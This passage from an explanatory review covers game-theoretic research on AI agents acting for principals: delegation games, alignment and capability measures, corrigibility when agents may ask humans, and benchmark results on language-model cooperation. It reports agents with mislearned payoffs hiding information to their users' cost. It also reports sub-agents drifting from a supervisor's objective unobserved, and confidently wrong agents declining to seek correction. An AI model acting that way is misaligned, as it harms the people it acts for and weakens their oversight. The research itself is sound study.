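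For a single outcome, the outsider pays the sum of what each player could gain by being the only one to deviate from it. Joint cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5 and R = 3 therefore costs (5 − 3) + (5 − 3) = 4. The outsider offers each player 2 if both cooperate, and slightly more than 1 to a player that cooperates alone. It pays the 4 but never has to pay the second offer, because nobody ends up cooperating alone.

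An outsider can secure an outcome with promises it never has to pay exactly when that outcome is already an equilibrium. In the workshop Stag Hunt, an outsider could promise 1.1 to any assistant that discloses while the other hides. Disclosing alone would then be worth 2.1, compared with 2 for joint hiding, so disclosing would become dominant. Both assistants would disclose, so the outsider would never have to pay. Such a promise could also restore cooperation between assistants that keep hiding after someone has corrected their rankings.

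The price of joint disclosure can fall even when the equilibrium stays the same. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the price is 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 1 after the first high swap and 0 after the second. The first swap halves the price, although both assistants still hide. The price is also low when a small error created the dilemma. If the owner's assistant has learned a T of 4.1 and an R of 4, and the renter's has the correct payoffs, the price is only 0.1.

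Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, measure something closer to altruism. They add a multiple α of the players' total payoff to each player's own payoff. The selfishness level is the smallest α at which an outcome with the highest total payoff is an equilibrium. To find it, Apt and Schäfer divide each tempted player's gain from leaving that outcome by the resulting loss to the group. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, a player who defects alone gains 2 and lowers the total by 1, from 6 to 5, so the selfishness level is 2.

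The table compares the three measures. Its last three games are the two-player examples of Willis and colleagues.

| Game | Self-interest level | Price of joint cooperation | Selfishness level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma: T=5, R=3, P=1, S=0 | 60% | 4 | 2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma: T=4, R=3, P=1, S=0 | 75% | 2 | 0.5 |
| Chicken: T=4, R=3, S=1, P=0 | 67% | 2 | 1 |
| Stag Hunt: R=4, T=3, P=1, S=0 | 67% | 0 | 0 |

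The measures disagree most about the Stag Hunt. Its price and selfishness level are zero because joint cooperation is already an equilibrium. Its self-interest level is below that of the second Prisoner's Dilemma, so by that measure it is harder to fix. Willis and colleagues require cooperation to be best even against a defector, and they object that Apt and Schäfer's weaker condition doesn't guarantee that players will reach the equilibrium. The objection is sound if the players distrust each other or have both just been defecting. But the Stag Hunt needs large transfers only if sharing is the only remedy, since a non-binding promise would work as well.

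A larger group can lower or raise the selfishness level, depending on the game. Apt and Schäfer calculate the level for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator pays a cost and gives a benefit to every other player. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the level falls from 0.5 for two players to about 0.04 for ten, because one player's cooperation helps more people. In a public goods game, where a central fund doubles all contributions and divides them equally, the level rises from 0.5 for four players to 0.8 for ten. In their version of the tragedy of the commons, the level is infinite because no finite weight on the common good makes optimal use of the resource an equilibrium.

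### Who has the power to change the game?

Willis and colleagues also object that Apt and Schäfer don't explain where the additional reward comes from. Whether any is needed depends on how one reads the formula, since Apt and Schäfer show that rescaling the payoffs can keep the total unchanged. In the first game in the table, rescaling gives each player three fifths of its own payoff and two fifths of the other's, which matches the contract with a self-interest level of 0.6. The mathematics is the same whether a developer builds in concern for others or two users sign a contract, but the two remedies require different powers.

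Building in altruism requires control over both assistants' preferences. A company that supplies both could do it, but a user who made just their own assistant altruistic would only invite exploitation. A contract requires both users to agree, a way to enforce the agreement and a currency that both value equally. We can't tell from payoff rankings whether such a currency exists.

An outside payer needs money, a reputation for keeping promises and the ability to see what each player did. The last is a problem in the workshop, where the renter may never find out what the owner's assistant hid. A regulator has the same problem. But if it can detect hiding, it can secure cooperation in the first game in the table by credibly threatening a fine of more than 2, and no one has to pay. An outsider that can only offer rewards has to spend 4 to get the same result.

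Any of these methods can also support cooperation that harms others. Willis and colleagues give the example of colluding firms, which would find a binding agreement to share profits as useful as two honest assistants would.

If the dilemma comes from an error in training, whoever trains the assistant can correct its ranking, but everyone else can only compensate for the error. The outsider who pays 0.1 to offset a T of 4.1 would have to pay it again in every negotiation to make an assistant do what its user already wanted.

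## What happens to the people an agent acts for when its preferences are slightly off?

An AI agent chooses by the payoffs it has learned, but the result affects its principal, the person it acts for. When the learned payoffs are wrong, the agents play a different game from the one their principals care about. In *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) call the first the agent game, the second the principal game, and the two together a delegation game.

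Suppose the owner's assistant has wrongly learned that hiding alone is worth 4.1 to its user, when it is worth 3. All the other payoffs are correct. The renter's payoff comes first, and the equilibria are in bold.

| Game | Renter's assistant | Owner's discloses | Owner's hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent game | discloses | 4, 4 | 1, 4.1 |
| | hides | 3, 1 | **2, 2** |
| Principal game | discloses | **4, 4** | 1, 3 |
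| | hides | 3, 1 | **2, 2** |

Hiding is now dominant for the owner's assistant. If the renter's assistant knows this, it hides too, and each principal gets 2 instead of 4. If it doesn't know and expects joint disclosure, it discloses while the owner's assistant hides, so the renter gets 1 and the owner gets 3.

The owner's assistant counts the second case as a success because it values the outcome at 4.1, more than the 4 from joint disclosure. In fact the owner loses 1, and the renter loses 3 even though her assistant had learned her preferences perfectly. Together they lose 4 in both cases. The owner loses 2 of that if the renter's assistant knows about the error but only 1 if it doesn't, so he is better off if nobody warns it.

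The owner may not notice his own loss either. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the economics of hidden action to a supervising agent that delegates subtasks to several others. If the supervisor can't observe what those agents do afterwards, they can depart from its objective. The owner is in a similar position because he sees a deal worth 3 and has no record of the one worth 4.

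Small errors can also add up when agents delegate to other agents. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) treats the gap between an agent's objective and its principal's welfare as a loss from delegation, where the principal is always the one at the end of the chain. Suppose the owner's assistant values hiding alone at 3.55 and passes the negotiation to a second agent, which adds another 0.55. The first agent would have disclosed, but the second values hiding alone at 4.1, so it hides.

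### Why perfect control is not enough

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes "vertical" coordination, between a principal and its agent, from "horizontal" coordination, among several principals whose preferences all count. Sourbut and colleagues study both together, calling them control and cooperation.

Their opening example has two self-driving cars that each choose between a motorway and a beachfront road. Each car prefers the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, and the passengers get payoffs of 2 and 3. But the first passenger would rather drive along the beach. If the first car had acted on that preference, the payoffs would have been 4 and 6. As in the workshop, the second passenger loses more, even though the second car's preferences were closer to those of its passenger.

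Better control isn't always enough, though it would have solved the problem for the two cars. Lemma 2 of the paper states that two agents can share their principals' preferences exactly, respond perfectly to each other, and still have only one equilibrium, in which the principals lose almost everything they could lose. The proof uses a Prisoner's Dilemma, for which payoffs of T = 1, R = 1 − x/2, P = x/2 and S = 0 work. Both agents defect, so each principal gets x/2 instead of the 1 − x/2 from mutual cooperation, a loss of 1 − x. If x is 0.02, each gets 0.01 instead of 0.99.

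Such a loss does not require a sharp conflict of interest, as Sourbut and colleagues show with the Traveller's Dilemma. In this game, two agents each name an amount. Both receive the lower amount, with a small bonus for the agent who named it and a small penalty for the other. Both prefer high amounts, but each wants to name slightly less than the other, so both end up naming the lowest amount possible. As the number of possible amounts grows, the agents' preferences become almost identical, while the principals' loss approaches the maximum.

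### Measuring alignment and capability

Sourbut and colleagues define four measures. The first, individual alignment, compares the payoffs of one agent with those of its principal:

alignment = 1 − ½ × ‖û − u‖

Here û and u are the principal's and agent's normalised payoffs, respectively, and ‖û − u‖ is the distance between them. Normalising is necessary because payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 express the same preferences as 40, 30, 20 and 10. The formula equals 1 if the preferences are identical and 0 if they are exactly opposite.

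The paper allows several ways to normalise. Its experiments subtract the average payoff, then divide by the Euclidean length (the square root of the sum of squares). Here is the calculation for the owner and his assistant, with payoffs in the order R, T, P, S.

1. The owner's payoffs are 4, 3, 2 and 1. Subtracting the average of 2.5 and dividing by the length of 2.24 gives 0.67, 0.22, −0.22 and −0.67.
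2. The assistant's payoffs are 4, 4.1, 2 and 1. Subtracting 2.775 and dividing by 2.65 gives 0.46, 0.50, −0.29 and −0.67.
3. The Euclidean distance between the two lists is 0.35, so the alignment is 1 − 0.35/2, or about 0.82.

The table compares this error with some others.

| What the owner's assistant has learned | Alignment | Is joint disclosure still an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Every payoff is ten times too high | 1 | Yes |
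| Hiding alone is worth 3.9 | 0.85 | Yes |
| Hiding alone is worth 4.1 | 0.82 | No |
| Joint disclosure and hiding alone are both worth 50 less than they are | 0.03 | Yes |

How well an assistant is aligned with its user is a poor guide to whether cooperation survives. The last assistant in the table has preferences almost opposite to its user's, yet this leaves the equilibria unchanged. It would do more harm if the two assistants could negotiate which equilibrium to choose, because it would push for joint hiding.

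A high enough alignment score guarantees that R exceeds T, but the threshold depends on the game. It is 0.84 in the workshop and 0.9964 in a Stag Hunt with payoffs of 100, 99, 2 and 1. An assistant that values hiding alone at 100.1 in that Stag Hunt has an alignment of 0.9960, just below the threshold, and if both assistants then hide, each principal gets 2 instead of 100. A developer who set a single pass mark for alignment could therefore guarantee that R exceeds T in one game but not in another.

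Individual capability measures how close an agent comes to its best response, judged by its own payoffs. If an assistant's partner always discloses, the assistant gets 4 by disclosing and 3 by hiding. Disclosing 90% of the time averages 3.9, which is 90% of the way from its worst response to its best, so its capability is 0.9. A bad response lowers capability whatever the reason for it. When the renter's assistant discloses to an assistant that hides, its capability is 0, even though it only lacked information about the other's error.

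Collective alignment measures how close the agents' preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total payoff. With the same normalisation, it is 0.37 in the correct workshop game, 0.27 when the owner's assistant values hiding alone at 3.9, and 0.26 at 4.1. Like individual alignment, it hardly changes when joint disclosure stops being an equilibrium.

Collective capability measures how far the agents improve on their worst equilibrium. In the workshop Stag Hunt, two agents that are each fully capable have a collective capability of 0 if both hide and 1 if both disclose. The improvement could come from communication, commitments, norms or institutions.

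### A smooth bound and a sudden loss

The main theorem limits how much the principals lose, on average, compared with the outcome that has the highest total for them:

average loss ≤ (4K/n) × Σ m̂ᵢ(1 − alignmentᵢ) + r × [(w₀ − wₑ) + (1 − C)(w* − w₀)] + remainder

In the first term, which covers misalignment, n is the number of principals, m̂ᵢ is the length used to normalise principal i's payoffs, and K is a constant that depends on the choice of norm and can be 1 here. In the second term, which covers capability, C is collective capability, w* is the agents' highest possible average payoff, w₀ is their average payoff in the worst equilibrium, and wₑ is the worst average payoff they might get if they respond to each other imperfectly. The factor r converts the agents' payoffs into the principals' units.

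The remainder is needed because agents may give their principals the wrong weights. Suppose one deal gives the renter 4 and the owner 1.5, while another gives the renter 1 and the owner 2. The first has the higher total. But if the owner's assistant multiplies all its payoffs by ten, the agents' total is 19 for the first deal and 21 for the second. Agents that maximise their own total choose the second, even though both agents have a perfect alignment score.

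The table applies the theorem to the workshop on either side of the swap, with both assistants choosing best responses.

| Learned value of hiding alone | What the assistants do | Alignment term | Rest of the bound | Limit on average loss | Actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | Both disclose | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 3.9 | Both hide | 0.67 | 1.88 | 2.54 | 2 |
| 4.1 | Both hide | 0.79 | 1.84 | 2.63 | 2 |

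A sudden loss is therefore possible even though the bound changes smoothly with alignment, because the theorem takes the agents' collective capability as given. The alignment term limits how much a principal and its agent can disagree about the difference between two outcomes, but it doesn't determine which outcome the agents reach. When the learned value rises from 3.9 to 4.1 and the agents switch from joint disclosure to joint hiding, the alignment term grows by only 0.12, but collective capability falls from 1 to 0, which adds 1.84 to the bound.

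In the Concord version of the workshop, the jump is in w₀ instead. Before the swap, joint disclosure is the only equilibrium, so w₀ is 4. After the swap, the only equilibrium is a one-sided win for the owner's assistant, and w₀ is 3.05.

*Computational and Data Requirements for Learning Generic Properties of Simulation-Based Games* (Cousins, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) gives the general reason. A small change in payoffs has only a small effect on the average payoff in any given outcome, but it can add or remove an equilibrium, so welfare at equilibrium can change sharply. The price of anarchy compares welfare at equilibrium with the best possible welfare. Cousins and colleagues conclude that no estimate of it is certain to converge on the right value as the payoff estimates improve.

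They also counted approximate equilibria in eight types of randomly generated game, using 100 games of each type. In random zero-sum games, false equilibria disappeared gradually as the tolerance for error shrank. In two other types, they all disappeared at once when the tolerance reached a cutoff. The workshop has a cutoff at 1, because each player would gain exactly 1 by leaving either outcome in which only one assistant discloses. Only the two true equilibria count when the tolerance is below 1, but all four outcomes count when it is 1.

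Imperfect responses can cause large losses too. Sourbut and colleagues prove that, however small the imperfection, there is a game in which perfect agents would all get their ideal result but slightly imperfect ones might get almost the worst possible result.

### What the simulations can tell us

Sourbut and colleagues tested their bounds on random delegation games. They held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, generating 25 games with about ten outcomes for each value. They averaged the principals' welfare over the outcomes that the agents' capabilities allowed. Welfare increased with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attribute to the ease of coordinating in small games. The pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, but the bounds were looser in larger games and when the other measures were low.

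These averages would look smooth even if welfare jumped in every game, because the jumps would come at different points. The researchers also set collective capability themselves instead of letting agents learn to play, so the simulations can't show how often a slight misalignment destroys a good equilibrium.

In another test, they estimated the measures from samples of outcomes in 100 random games of various sizes. Alignment was far easier to estimate than capability, because judging capability requires comparing what agents achieved with alternatives that may never have occurred. An auditor might therefore measure the alignments of 0.85 and 0.82 in the workshop quite accurately, but would still have to compare R and T to find out which assistant would abandon joint disclosure.

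### Errors that help

Some errors benefit the principals. Suppose the principals are in a Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 1, but both assistants value joint disclosure at 4.1 instead of 3. The assistants then play a Stag Hunt. If each is at least 91% confident that the other will disclose, both disclose, and each principal gets 3. Accurate assistants would both hide, and each principal would get 2. Each mistaken assistant has an alignment score of 0.82, the same as for the error that ended cooperation in the workshop, so the score doesn't distinguish helpful errors from harmful ones.

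Whether the owner should want his assistant corrected depends on whether the renter's assistant would learn of the correction. If it did, it would hide too, and the owner's payoff would fall from 3 to 2. If it didn't, the owner's payoff would rise to 4 and the renter's would fall to 1.

*What to maximize if you must* proves a more general result. With very few exceptions, whatever the game and whatever the way of distorting one player's payoffs, that player gains from some amount of distortion because it changes how opponents play. Evolution that favours higher payoffs therefore wouldn't eliminate such distortions. However, a distortion that helps one player may hurt the other. The table shows the payoffs, with the renter's first, when only the owner's assistant makes an error.

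| Principals' game | Error in the owner's assistant | Payoffs without the error | If the renter's assistant knows | If it doesn't know and hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt, with both hiding | Values disclosing alone at 2.1 instead of 1 | 2, 2 | 4, 4 | 3, 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Values joint disclosure at 4.1 instead of 3, and disclosing alone at 2.1 instead of 1 | 2, 2 | 4, 1 | 4, 1 |
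| Chicken | Values joint hiding at 2.1 instead of 1 | 2, 4 or 4, 2 | 2, 4 | 1, 1 |

In the Stag Hunt, the owner's generous assistant discloses no matter what the renter's assistant does. If the renter's assistant knows this, it discloses too, and nobody is worse off. Otherwise the owner loses out. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, he loses out whether or not the renter's assistant knows. The total payoff rises from 4 to 5, but he loses 1 and the renter gains 2. The same happens when a developer deliberately makes only one assistant altruistic, but in that case the owner never agreed to it and may not know about it.

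The error in Chicken makes the owner's assistant tougher because the risk of a collapsed deal no longer deters it. If the renter's assistant has this information, it gives way. An owner who discovered the error would have a reason to keep it, or even to advertise it. Economists use "strategic delegation" to mean choosing an agent for its effect on other players. Sourbut and colleagues mention it but don't focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agent.

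### Would the agents accept correction?

The owner could avoid the loss in the workshop if his assistant asked him before hiding. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) analyses when agents in a shared game would choose to ask. Each agent can take one of two ordinary actions or ask a human to choose between them. The human chooses the better action for the agent with probability p and the worse one otherwise. A game is "corrigible" if its only equilibrium is for both agents to ask.

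In a simpler version, only one agent can ask, and the human sees the other player's move before answering. The agent should ask if that has a higher expected payoff than either ordinary action. Suppose the renter's assistant is certain to disclose, and the owner's assistant thinks that hiding alone is equally likely to be worth 3 or 4.1. Compared with disclosing, asking gains 0.1 if the value is 4.1 and the owner answers correctly, but loses 1 if the value is 3 and he answers wrongly. Asking is therefore better only if

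0.1p > 1 − p,

which means that the assistant must expect the owner to be right more than 91% of the time. Asking is better than hiding as long as p is above 9%.

An assistant that is certain of the wrong value has no reason to ask its owner. If it is sure that hiding alone is worth 4.1, it expects a perfectly reliable owner to tell it to hide and would consider any other answer a mistake. This kind of correction can therefore help an assistant that doubts what it has learned, but not one that is confidently wrong by the same amount.

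Dable-Heath and colleagues prove that if the human is always right, asking is worthwhile whenever the agent is at all uncertain about which action is better. If the human answers at random, the agent is at best indifferent to asking, and if the human is always wrong, it never asks. Averaging over all pairs of symmetric two-by-two games, they found that the less reliable the human was, the more uncertain agents had to be about the game before they would ask.

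The researchers also computed equilibria for two agents that could each ask a human when unsure which of two games they were playing. When each agent had a clear best action in both games, a more reliable human made them more willing to ask. But when one of the games had no pure equilibrium, an agent sometimes became less willing to ask as the human became more reliable. This is probably because each agent's probabilities in a mixed equilibrium depend on what keeps the other indifferent, so better advice also changes how the other agent behaves. This matters for small errors because some single swaps, such as the one from Stag Hunt–Concord to Stag Hunt–Chicken, lead to games with no pure equilibrium.

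In the model, the human follows a fixed rule and doesn't try to influence the agents. Dable-Heath and colleagues also point out that an agent that asks before every action is no longer autonomous, and that learning might take agents out of the conditions under which they ask.

Even perfect answers would only make the agents play the principals' own game. In the workshop, this makes joint disclosure an equilibrium again. But if each principal really would rather be the only one who hides, both will tell their assistants to hide, and the result will be the bad equilibrium of Lemma 2.

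## How do language-model agents react when payoffs or wording change?

The assistants in the examples so far compare payoffs exactly and act on any difference. Most real AI agents run on large language models, which read a description of a situation and write a reply. Such an agent might not respond to a payoff swap, and it might respond to changes that shouldn't matter. Researchers have been testing for both since 2023 by having models play games.

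Experiments with language-model agents make three kinds of changes. Some change the order of the payoffs, for instance by raising T above R. Others change the payoffs' sizes but not their order, for instance by multiplying them all by ten. A third group changes only the description, for instance by calling the players friends instead of business rivals. Only a change in order moves a game to another point on the map. An agent that cared only about the stated payoffs would ignore a new description. It would also ignore multiplication, which doesn't change any equilibrium or confidence threshold.

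### Changing the order of the payoffs

*TMGBench* tested whether 12 models could find the equilibria of all 144 games, with four attempts at each. GPT-4o gave a completely correct answer 52% of the time when it answered at once and 80% when it reasoned first. Three reasoning models (o3-mini, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek's reasoner) each scored above 93%.

The researchers also compared each model's answers for a game with its answers for the mirror image, where the players trade places. A score of 0% means the answers mirrored each other perfectly. GPT-4o scored 28% when it answered immediately, and Qwen3-32B scored less than 1%. A model with a high score might respond to a swap in the row player's payoffs but not to the same swap in the column player's.

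Finding an equilibrium is different from choosing an action. In an early test of how models act, *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (2023), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had three models play each other in ten-round games from several families, including win-win games and relatives of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The models did best in the win-win games, where the best choice is obvious, and GPT-4 generally did best overall. These results are for whole families, so they don't show how play changes between two neighbouring games.

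An experiment by Lorè and Heydari compares the four games that differ only in whether they involve greed (T>R) and fear (P>S). Each model made 300 choices per game and story. One story is about two chief executives at a business meeting, and the other is about two friends looking for a compromise. The table shows how often the models cooperated. The figures are approximate because Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Same Game, Different Story*, read them off the published charts.

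| Model and story | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt | Concord |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, business | 9% | 13% | 17% | 19% |
| GPT-4, business | 0% | 0% | 82% | 100% |
| LLaMa-2, business | 3% | 14% | 57% | 86% |
| GPT-3.5, friends | 32% | 34% | 34% | 43% |
| GPT-4, friends | 99% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| LLaMa-2, friends | 91% | 93% | 100% | 100% |

In the business story, removing greed (changing T>R to R>T) raised GPT-4's cooperation from 0% in the Prisoner's Dilemma to 82% in the Stag Hunt, and from 0% in Chicken to 100% in Concord. Fear made no difference when greed was present and lowered cooperation by 18 points when it was absent. LLaMa-2 showed a weaker version of the same pattern. In the story about friends, however, both models cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs.

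All four games are symmetric, so moving from one column to another changes both players' rankings. The drop from 82% to 0% could come from the model's own temptation, its expectation that the other player is now tempted, or both.

*GT-HarmBench* tests 15 newer models on 1,535 stories about AI risks, such as two states deciding whether to limit autonomous weapons. Each story fits one of six symmetric games with payoffs between −10 and 10, but the main test left these numbers out of the prompt. Each model played against itself. The table shows how often seven of the models reached an outcome with the highest total payoff. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, that outcome is mutual cooperation. In Chicken, it sometimes includes an outcome where one player gives way.

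| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 87% | 84% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% | 31% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 66% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% | 26% |
| Average of all 15 | 47% | 77% | 57% |

Gemini 3 Flash followed the payoffs most closely. It seldom cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma and usually did in the other two games. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both cooperated less in the Stag Hunt than in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is harder to explain because removing the temptation to defect should not make a player less cooperative. Each game used different stories, however, so the models may have been responding to the subject matter.

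In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by presenting only the payoffs, in the same format each time. They told the models to maximise their own points in a single round and collected ten replies per decision. Nine models played a Prisoner's Dilemma with T=3, R=2, P=1 and S=0. Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.5 27B defected practically every time, but the older GPT-4o did not.

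Five of the nine models also played Chicken and the Stag Hunt. In Chicken, with T=1, R=0, S=−1 and P=−10, most of them cooperated with a probability of 90%, which is the mixed equilibrium for those payoffs. In the Stag Hunt, where a player who hunts the stag alone gets 0 and two players who both hunt hare get 3 each, they mostly hunted the stag. This is better evidence that recent models respond to the order of payoffs, although the sizes of the payoffs also changed, and the order changed for both players.

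Models differ much more when the Prisoner's Dilemma lasts several rounds. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models on 38 games in nearly 52,000 trials. Its Prisoner's Dilemma lasted ten rounds, with payoffs of T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, while success in coordination games ranged only from 62% to 85%. Which company made a model was a better predictor of its cooperation than its size or reasoning ability, which suggests that the differences come from training.

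Cooperation rates can also differ greatly between versions of a model. OpenAI's small models went from 50% cooperation (GPT-4o Mini) to 1.5% (GPT-5 Nano), while Google's Flash models went from 8% (Gemini 2.0) to 57% (Gemini 3). A user whose assistant moves to a newer model could therefore end up with a less cooperative negotiator, even if the instructions and payoffs stay the same.

### Changing the size but not the order

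Multiplying every payoff by the same number above one shouldn't affect a perfectly precise player, but it might affect an imprecise one. In the quantal response model, larger payoffs make a player more likely to choose the action that pays more, so this change should produce more defection in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always pays more.

In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) multiplied the payoffs of a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma by 0.1, 1 and 10. They ran 40 games per setting with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, in English and Vietnamese, and found that cooperation varied with the incentives and the language.

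A larger follow-up, *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), ran 10,000 ten-round games in five languages, with payoffs scaled by ten multipliers from 0.01 to 1,000. Each of the five models played against itself. The payoffs were penalties, so lower was better: 0 for defecting alone, 2 for joint cooperation, 6 for joint defection and 10 for cooperating alone. The prompt told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish.

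The second column of the table shows the lowest and highest cooperation rates across the ten multipliers. The last two columns show the increase in cooperation, in percentage points, when the prompt called the agents cooperative instead of selfish.

| Model | Cooperation across multipliers | Effect of "cooperative", multipliers up to 0.1 | Effect of "cooperative", multipliers from 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
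| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% to 45% | −22 | +21 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% to 68% | −14 | +2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% to 87% | −46 | +22 |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% to 49% | −91 | −68 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% to 91% | −44 | −30 |

Multiplying the payoffs changed cooperation in all five models, contrary to the prediction that it would have no effect. The largest changes came from multipliers below 1, while multipliers above 1 had no consistent effect. GPT-5.4 Nano and Grok 4.20 cooperated more at higher stakes, the opposite of what quantal response predicts for a single round. Other models moved in different directions, so average cooperation across models varied by only 15 points, compared with 64 for Grok 4.20 alone.

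The negative numbers are stranger because they mean agents cooperated more after the prompt called them selfish. Han and colleagues don't establish why. The models may sometimes have treated the penalties as rewards. The penalty for cooperating is 10 if the other player defects and 2 if it cooperates, while the penalty for defecting is 6 and 0. A selfish agent that read these numbers as rewards would expect to do better by cooperating whatever the other player did, so it would cooperate every time and be scored as a perfect cooperator.

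Some of the prompts make it easy to mistake penalties for rewards. The Arabic and Chinese versions list penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. The earlier study by Huynh and colleagues is also ambiguous. They describe the same numbers as payoffs with T=10, which would make the second option defection, yet they count it as cooperation. Treating penalties as rewards reverses the whole ranking, an error of six swaps. If the models made this mistake, the multipliers may have changed how often they misread the game more than how strongly they favoured cooperation.

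Kundu and colleagues multiplied their payoffs by 3 and by 10 and saw no qualitative change in the behaviour of five models. This is consistent with the larger study, where the big effects came from multiplying payoffs by fractions. Kundu and colleagues also used a simpler prompt, with points to maximise and no personas.

The main experiment varied what each model was told about the other agent. The prompt gave a similarity score, from 0% to 100%, for how closely the other agent's decision-making matched the model's own. In standard game theory this shouldn't matter in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because defection is dominant. But six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% but went back to defecting at higher scores,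 and GPT-4o mixed its choices at every level.

Many of the models explained their choice with an expected-value calculation. Suppose the other agent makes the same choice with probability s and otherwise defects. Cooperating then brings 2s on average, and defecting brings 1, so cooperation is better when s is above 50%. In general, the threshold is

(T − R) / (T − P)

when T − R equals P − S, as it does here. This is the same expression as the weight on the future that permanent retaliation requires. A few models instead assumed that an agent that didn't make the same choice would make the opposite one. Cooperating then brings 2s and defecting brings s + 3(1 − s), so the threshold rises to 75%.

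The formula also shows why some changes in payoff size should affect behaviour. Kundu and colleagues raised the benefit that each player gets from the other's cooperation by 3, so that T=6, R=5, P=1 and S=0. The order of the payoffs stays the same, but the threshold falls from 50% to 20%. A larger increase lowered it to about 10%. After these changes, Gemini, DeepSeek and Gemma reached almost full cooperation at scores between 10% and 30%. These models therefore responded when changes in the gaps between payoffs lowered the threshold, although they had ignored a multiplication that left it the same.

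In another variant, the prompt ranked the outcomes for each player but gave no numbers. The overall pattern was similar, but the models cooperated less at intermediate scores. In their written reasoning, they usually filled in their own numbers, most often the standard 3, 2, 1 and 0. A language model may therefore respond to payoff sizes it has supplied itself, even when the prompt gives only rankings.

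The similarity score had different effects in the other games. In the Stag Hunt, the models already tended to cooperate, and a low score made them cooperate less. Claude Haiku 4.5 hunted the stag less often with any score below 80% than with no score, but still at least half the time. In Chicken, most scores led the models to give way every time. At 0%, however, Gemma always drove straight and Gemini did so 30% of the time, reasoning that a completely different driver would not do the same.

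*GT-HarmBench* found a similar but more worrying result when it added passages to its stories that let the players exchange messages or sign contracts. These additions helped on average, but in Chicken the models often drove straight once they had learned that the other side would swerve. The share of games in which both crashed rose from 6% to 38% with contracts and to 26% with messages. Driving straight is the best response to a driver who swerves, but in these games both sides reasoned that way and crashed.

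### Changing only the description

*GT-HarmBench* also tested wording by adding the numerical payoffs to its Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken stories. This lowered the share of results with the highest total payoff by an average of 10.6 percentage points across 14 models. The drop was 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and a few others, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o hardly changed.

Removing the story had a much larger effect. With the stories, both sides cooperated in 47% of the 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas. Given only the payoffs, the models chose the equilibrium, defection, 91% of the time on average. A story can legitimately change what is at stake. For example, a defence minister may care about casualties that the payoffs don't include, so the model may be acting on different payoffs from those in the table.

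The order in which options are listed also affects the models' choices. In coordination games, where both players only need to pick the same option, the models succeeded 85% of the time when the options always came in the same order. Shuffling the order lowered their success rate by 10.5 percentage points, so part of the success came from picking whichever option was listed first.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, measured several such effects in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma with T=5, R=3, P=1 and S=0. They ran 30 games per condition with each of four models and changed one part of the prompt at a time:

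- The persona described a strategic player who aims to maximise its payoff, as a paragraph, a bullet list or a table.
- The framing presented the same payoffs in standard game-theory terms, in moral terms or in terms of risk.
- The memory showed previous rounds as a table or a narrative, with or without summary statistics.

The table gives the largest percentage-point difference in cooperation between any two versions when two copies of a model played each other. An asterisk marks differences that were not statistically significant.

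| Model | Persona format | Framing | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 75.2 | 19.3 | 6.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.7 | 3.3 | 2.7* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.0 | 9.0* | 13.8* |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 1.0* |

For GPT-5.2, changing the description of the player from a paragraph to a bullet list lowered cooperation from 98% to 23%, although the player and its goal stayed the same. That drop is as large as the difference between many pairs of games in the earlier tables. Framing had smaller effects, and the way the prompt presented earlier rounds had the smallest.

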